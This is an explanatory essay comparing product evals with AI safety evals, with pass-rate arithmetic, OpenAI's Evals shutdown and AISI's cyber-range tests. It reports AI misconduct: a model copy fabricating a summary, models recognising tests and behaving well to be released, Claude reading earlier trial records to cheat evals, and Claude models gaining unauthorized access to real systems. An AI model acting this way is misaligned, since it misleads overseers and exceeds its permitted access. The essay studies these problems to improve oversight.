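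Critics of evals can fairly point out that a well-funded team ran its tests for weeks, saw nothing wrong with the length limit, and learned of the problem from customers. On reasoning effort, a correct measurement didn't prevent a bad decision. But the episode counts at least as much against relying on staff use and complaints. Anthropic makes the model, and its engineers use Claude Code constantly, so both of Shankar's conditions for lighter methods held. The staff still missed the caching bug, and more than a month passed before complaints led Anthropic to restore the higher effort setting. Anthropic also needed an eval to connect the drop in quality to one instruction. Lighter methods may be enough to build a good product but not to protect it from small losses in quality with each release.

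### Why small losses are hard to see

Suppose a product passes 80% of the 50 tasks in its eval. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percentage points either way. A drop of three points amounts to one and a half tasks, which a team couldn't tell from luck.

To detect a drop of size *d* from a pass rate *p*, a team that tests the old and new versions on separate sets of tasks needs roughly

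*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

tasks for each version. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real drop. With *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.03, the answer is about 2,800. (A more exact calculation, which allows for the slightly greater spread at 77%, gives about 2,900.)

Running both versions on the same tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed, because tasks with the same result both times no longer add noise. If only one task in ten changes its result, with 6.5% newly failing and 3.5% newly passing, about 870 tasks are enough. That is still far more than the 20 to 50 that Anthropic's guide suggests starting with.

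Anthropic found the drop caused by the length limit by running a broader set of evals, which suggests that the choice of tasks mattered. It doesn't blame sample size for missing the drop earlier, but a team with a small suite could have had the right tasks and still missed a drop of that size.

### How many teams run evals

Good figures are scarce. *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone* (Pan, 2025) cites a survey by LangChain, which sells eval tools. In the survey, 52% of organizations ran offline evals (on stored test cases), 37% ran online evals (on live traffic), and 32% named quality as their main barrier to putting a product into use. Pan sees a connection between these figures, but they don't show whether the organizations with quality problems were the ones without evals.

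Van der Maden and colleagues conducted 19 interviews in early 2025, without vendor backing, and found that most of the practitioners started with vibe checks. That many interviews can't establish how common any practice was, and habits may have changed quickly. By August 2026 Steve thought few serious AI products lacked an eval suite. That is one writer's impression, and it is hard to reconcile with the LangChain figures unless many of those organizations' products were small or experimental.

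### OpenAI closes its hosted platform

While that dispute continued, OpenAI announced that it would close its hosted Evals platform, a separate product from the open-source framework. Developers could run tests on the platform through the dashboard and, from April 2025, through an API (an interface that other programs can call). In the example from OpenAI's guide, a developer uploads support tickets that a person has labelled "Hardware", "Software" or "Other", and a grader checks whether the model's answer matches the label exactly.

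In October 2025 OpenAI was still promoting better tools for this work. Its *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) listed "manual eval pipelines" among the difficulties of building agents. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo, whose widely used open-source program runs evals and attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses. OpenAI planned to continue the open-source project and, once the purchase closed, to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents.

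According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the closure of the hosted platform on 3 June 2026. Existing evals were to become read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and API were to shut down on 30 November. On 1 December, *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) still described the shutdown as scheduled, so it remains unconfirmed whether the service went offline on 30 November.

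OpenAI recommends Promptfoo as the replacement. *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how to rebuild an eval there by hand. The developer copies the prompts, model choice, test cases and grading rules into a configuration file. They can keep this file with the product's code and run the eval on their own machine. Old results don't carry over to the new runs. Scores based on text similarity may differ, and OpenAI advises checking every rebuilt grader, especially an LLM judge, before relying on it to catch regressions. Without this check, a team could mistake a change in the grader for a change in its product.

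Some users expected an easier move. In *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's forum, cboisen reported looking for a button to export a ready-to-run Promptfoo configuration but finding only a JSONL download. Another participant explained that such a file contains the results of a finished run but not enough information to repeat it. Gonzales warns that if a company's release process calls the closed service and treats the missing result as harmless, the release can go ahead with no test at all.

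The closing is poor evidence that developers have stopped testing. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, and it scheduled its Agent Builder and reusable prompts to end on the same day. It directed the platform's users to another eval tool. In September, three months after announcing the closure, it published several new worked examples on evals, including one on customer-support agents. In late November, it still described writing evals as "essential" to reliable applications in its guide to the closing platform.

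The move does change who controls the tests, because developers can keep the configuration files on their own machines and will still have them if OpenAI closes a service. But developers also use evals to choose between OpenAI's models and those of its competitors, and OpenAI has agreed to buy Promptfoo, the tool it recommends for this. Promptfoo's code is open, so developers can at least inspect how it runs the comparison.

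## How product evals differ from safety evals, and where the two are confused

People used "evals" for both product tests and safety tests from the start. In early 2023, within weeks of OpenAI's release of its Evals framework, Beth Barnes gave a talk on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI could kill everyone or do comparable permanent damage. She wanted somebody to have the job of examining each new model and deciding whether it was that dangerous, and she also called the tests "evals".

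Her team was testing whether people could get a language model to copy itself onto new servers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They gave the model tools for running code and handing subtasks to copies of itself, trained it further to use them, and assigned it parts of the job. In one trial, text-davinci-003, then among OpenAI's most capable public models, had to improve the program that ran it. One copy searched the code for a feature, got a blank result, and wrote a made-up summary for the copy that had delegated the work.

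A product team would treat the failure in that trial as a bug to fix. Barnes found it reassuring, because the only reason to consider the model safe was that it couldn't do the job, whether or not it would refuse. Her team also sometimes corrected a mistake by hand to see whether the model then finished the task or ran into five new problems. Such help would ruin a product eval, but it helped the team estimate how close the model was to succeeding.

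### What a safety eval measures

Barnes described a dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. Developers also run alignment evaluations, which test what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users. Both differ from product evals in purpose and usually in set-up.

| | Product eval | Safety eval |
| --- | --- | --- |
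| What people test | An application, with its instructions and tools | Usually a model, sometimes without its safeguards |
| Question | Does it usually do its job? | Could it cause serious harm? |
| Effort to draw out the best performance | The set-up that customers will use | For dangerous capabilities, extra tools, training, computing time and attempts |
| Who acts on the result | The product team | The developer's leadership, outside evaluators, governments |
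| Cost of a wrong pass | Complaints, lost customers, a reversed release | Possibly harm that nobody can undo |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a clear example on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is its hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network on which it tests hacking ability. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI says it gave the network stronger security than its earlier ranges and did not deliberately leave a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, and its median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

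Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that AISI's test doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company's network. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version, no security team was watching the simulated network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

This would be a badly designed product eval, since ordinary customers never get that configuration. Removing the safeguards makes sense for a safety eval, because a user may find a way around them and someone who stole the model could run it without them. However, the missing defenders and the set-up error do limit the result, since an attacker can't count on either.

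People who act on such a result also use a different standard of proof. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, has a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that early evaluations could not rule out this level, and that it had scaled up its security controls and the testing of its safeguards. OpenAI acted because it lacked evidence that the model fell short of the Critical level, whereas a product team normally wants evidence that a feature works before it acts. AISI later said that the Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating for both models, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess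 their defences.

### Rare failures and repeated attempts

In an example from the technical publisher O'Reilly, a support bot that handles 5,000 conversations a day with a 95% success rate fails 250 times a day. A company might accept that if a typical failure is a clumsy answer that staff can correct, but it could not accept the bot giving one customer's bank details to another 250 times a day.

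Suppose the team runs 300 trials and never sees that severe failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The perfect score is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or 50 cases a day. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. The team would need about 15,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one case a day, and about 5.5 million to lower it to one case a year.

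Even these figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. They are of little use for predicting whether someone who deliberately looks for a request that makes the bot fail will find one. Product teams in medicine or banking have the same problem, so the arithmetic depends on the harm at stake, not on whether the test is a product eval or a safety eval.

A model can be dangerous even if it succeeds only occasionally. A bot that completed 5% of its tasks would be useless, but an attacker whose model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting in at least once in 50 independent attempts.

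Failures in a safety eval are also harder to interpret than successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at about 78% on that network and under those conditions. When a model fails, the testers may not have drawn out its full ability. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes its measured capability, so a model that never succeeds under one limit might succeed under a higher one.

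### Improving a system until it passes

In its guide to agent evals, Anthropic tells product teams to "iterate until the agent performs well". This works because the tests measure what the customer wants. If an agent learns to issue correct refunds across varied cases, it hardly matters why it does so. If the tests are too narrow, customers complain about the failures they missed, and the team can reverse the change.

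In an alignment evaluation, testers watch a model in a limited number of situations and infer how it will behave in others. If the developer trains the model on those situations, or picks the version that happens to do well in them, the results can improve while the inferences about other situations are still wrong.

A critic raised this problem in 2025 about Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, the report on the model's abilities and risks that was published with it. Anthropic had run the same evals on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide the training. The critic suspected that Anthropic had an unstated rule of continuing until enough tests passed and then releasing the model. Any model released under that rule passes, so a pass is weak evidence of safety. A model that had in effect memorized the tested cases would pass, and so would a deceptive one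 that recognized the tests and behaved well in order to get released.

Choosing a model by its test results can make the tests less reliable, even if the developer never trains on them. Suppose each flawed version of a model has a 10% chance of passing. If the results were independent, a developer who tested up to 20 flawed versions and stopped at the first pass would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of ending up with a flawed model that passed. Snapshots of one model resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still exceed 10% unless they all passed or failed together.

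Two of the system card's co-authors replied. One denied that Anthropic had trained the model on data matching a fixed set of alignment tests, or had worked very hard to improve its results, but conceded that a similar problem would arise if a developer kept going until its best investigators could no longer provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic had justified releasing Claude Opus 4 on the grounds that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and the assessment had never been meant as proof of safety.

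The other co-author acknowledged that Anthropic had not held back any evals until the end. When the team had relied heavily on one eval in training, it gave more weight to others. The co-author also thought a deceptive model would probably have slipped up in an earlier snapshot.

These are fair answers for Claude Opus 4, but the argument from the model's weakness becomes less convincing as models improve. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The suspicion about training also remains. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether developers have simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks they report.

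Developers can guard against memorized answers by holding some tests back from training and consulting them rarely, but this doesn't help if the model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic measures this awareness by having a judge review each audit transcript along with evidence from inside the model. Awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the good results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

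Training towards the score is useful, however, when testers want to know the most a model can do. Barnes recommended training models to do well on dangerous tasks, because this makes it hard for a model to keep hiding an ability. A high score then shows that the model has the ability. But if developers train a model to look harmless on certain tests, those tests become poor evidence that it is harmless.

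### Where the shared vocabulary misleads

The best-documented confusion over the word "evals" comes from its several meanings in testing and has little to do with safety. The O'Reilly article complains that people who say "We should build evals" usually mean LLM judges, while people who ask how a new GPT model's evals look mean benchmarks. "How many evals do you have?" might refer to test examples or to metrics. The writers came to dislike the word so much that they avoid it when explaining the whole process of checking a product, and they propose naming the separate parts instead.

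OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) uses the word "evals" for two kinds of test. "Frontier evals" measure how well models perform in different domains, while "contextual evals" cover one organization's product or workflow. In its example, a company wants to turn promising sales emails into scheduled demonstrations while staying on brand. No general test of a model can establish that the model will do this well.

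Both proposals separate the model from the product, the distinction most businesses need, but neither has a category for tests of whether a model is dangerous. A reader of OpenAI's primer could reasonably classify Zero Energy as one of the "frontier evals" because it tests a frontier model, which would put a warning in the same category as a quality score.

Several other terms have different meanings in the two fields:

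- A "capability eval" in product work holds tasks that a team wants its agent to learn. AISI's "cyber capability evaluations" measure abilities that could help an attacker.
- "Red teaming" in Promptfoo means attacking an application to find its security weaknesses. AISI files a study under "Red Team" in which GPT-6 Astra itself carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations.
- "Safety evaluations", in Anthropic's September 2026 system card, cover how the model handles requests that touch on its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The card treats catastrophic risks separately.

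OpenAI's open-source repository also contains both product and safety evals. It includes tests of everyday tasks as well as MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. OpenAI reported MakeMeSay results as a measure of persuasion in its December 2024 system card for the o1 model. A developer who found the test in the registry might mistake it for a way to improve a sales bot.

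That mistake is an inference from the overlap, not a documented case, and so are two larger errors that the vocabulary could cause. Someone might read a good product score as evidence of safety, although a bot that handles 95% of refunds correctly may run on a model that can break into networks. Someone might also read a reassuring safety report as evidence of quality. The Claude Code regressions of spring 2026 came from changes to the product, so even a flawless safety report on the models would not have revealed them.

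Sometimes a single score serves both purposes. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have "the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released". That would be a reason for a company to use the models to find flaws in its own software, but also a warning to a government assessing the risk of attacks.

### Faults and doubts in safety work

Safety evals fail in many of the same ways as product evals. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has a benchmark that estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. According to Anthropic's guide, several of the benchmark's tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models such as Claude lost points for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better.

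A fault like this makes a product team waste time on a problem that doesn't exist, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation it makes a model look weaker than it is, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Faults can also inflate a score. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal evals by reading the records of earlier trials, and AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Both organizations treat reading transcripts as part of evaluation, much as Husain and Shankar do for products, and AISI publishes software to help with it.

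A faulty set-up can even cause harm during the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. The fourth turned up in August, in transcripts that the search had missed.

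Outside reviewers have also found that safety evals can leave large doubts. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

METR's October review dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk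 if there were one. Their own evidence was limited to Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing.

METR had extensive non-public data for its November review, and some disagreement remained. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

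In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) proposed four criteria for judging a safety eval and worried that many proposals met none of them. Testers should be able to measure the result rigorously, with few arbitrary choices that could skew it. The eval should also register progress over a wide range of ability, concern something clearly worrying (such as hacking or deception), and prompt a useful response.

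Zero Energy does well on most of these. Breaking into a network is a fairly definite outcome and an obvious worry, and the result prompted official advice. Its weakness is that the pass rate can't separate the two newer models from each other or from anything stronger, because both succeeded every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Time and cost can still separate models, since GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, far more than its successor.

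Ngo gave AI that automates AI research as an example of a less useful target, because he thought it would alarm only people who already feared catastrophe. Daniel Eth replied that many people dismiss such fears as science fiction and would change their minds if they saw it happening. Ngo also expected demonstrations and "warning shots" to drive more action than evals. Anthropic's September 2026 system card offers some support for this. The company raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cyber evaluations rather than their scores.
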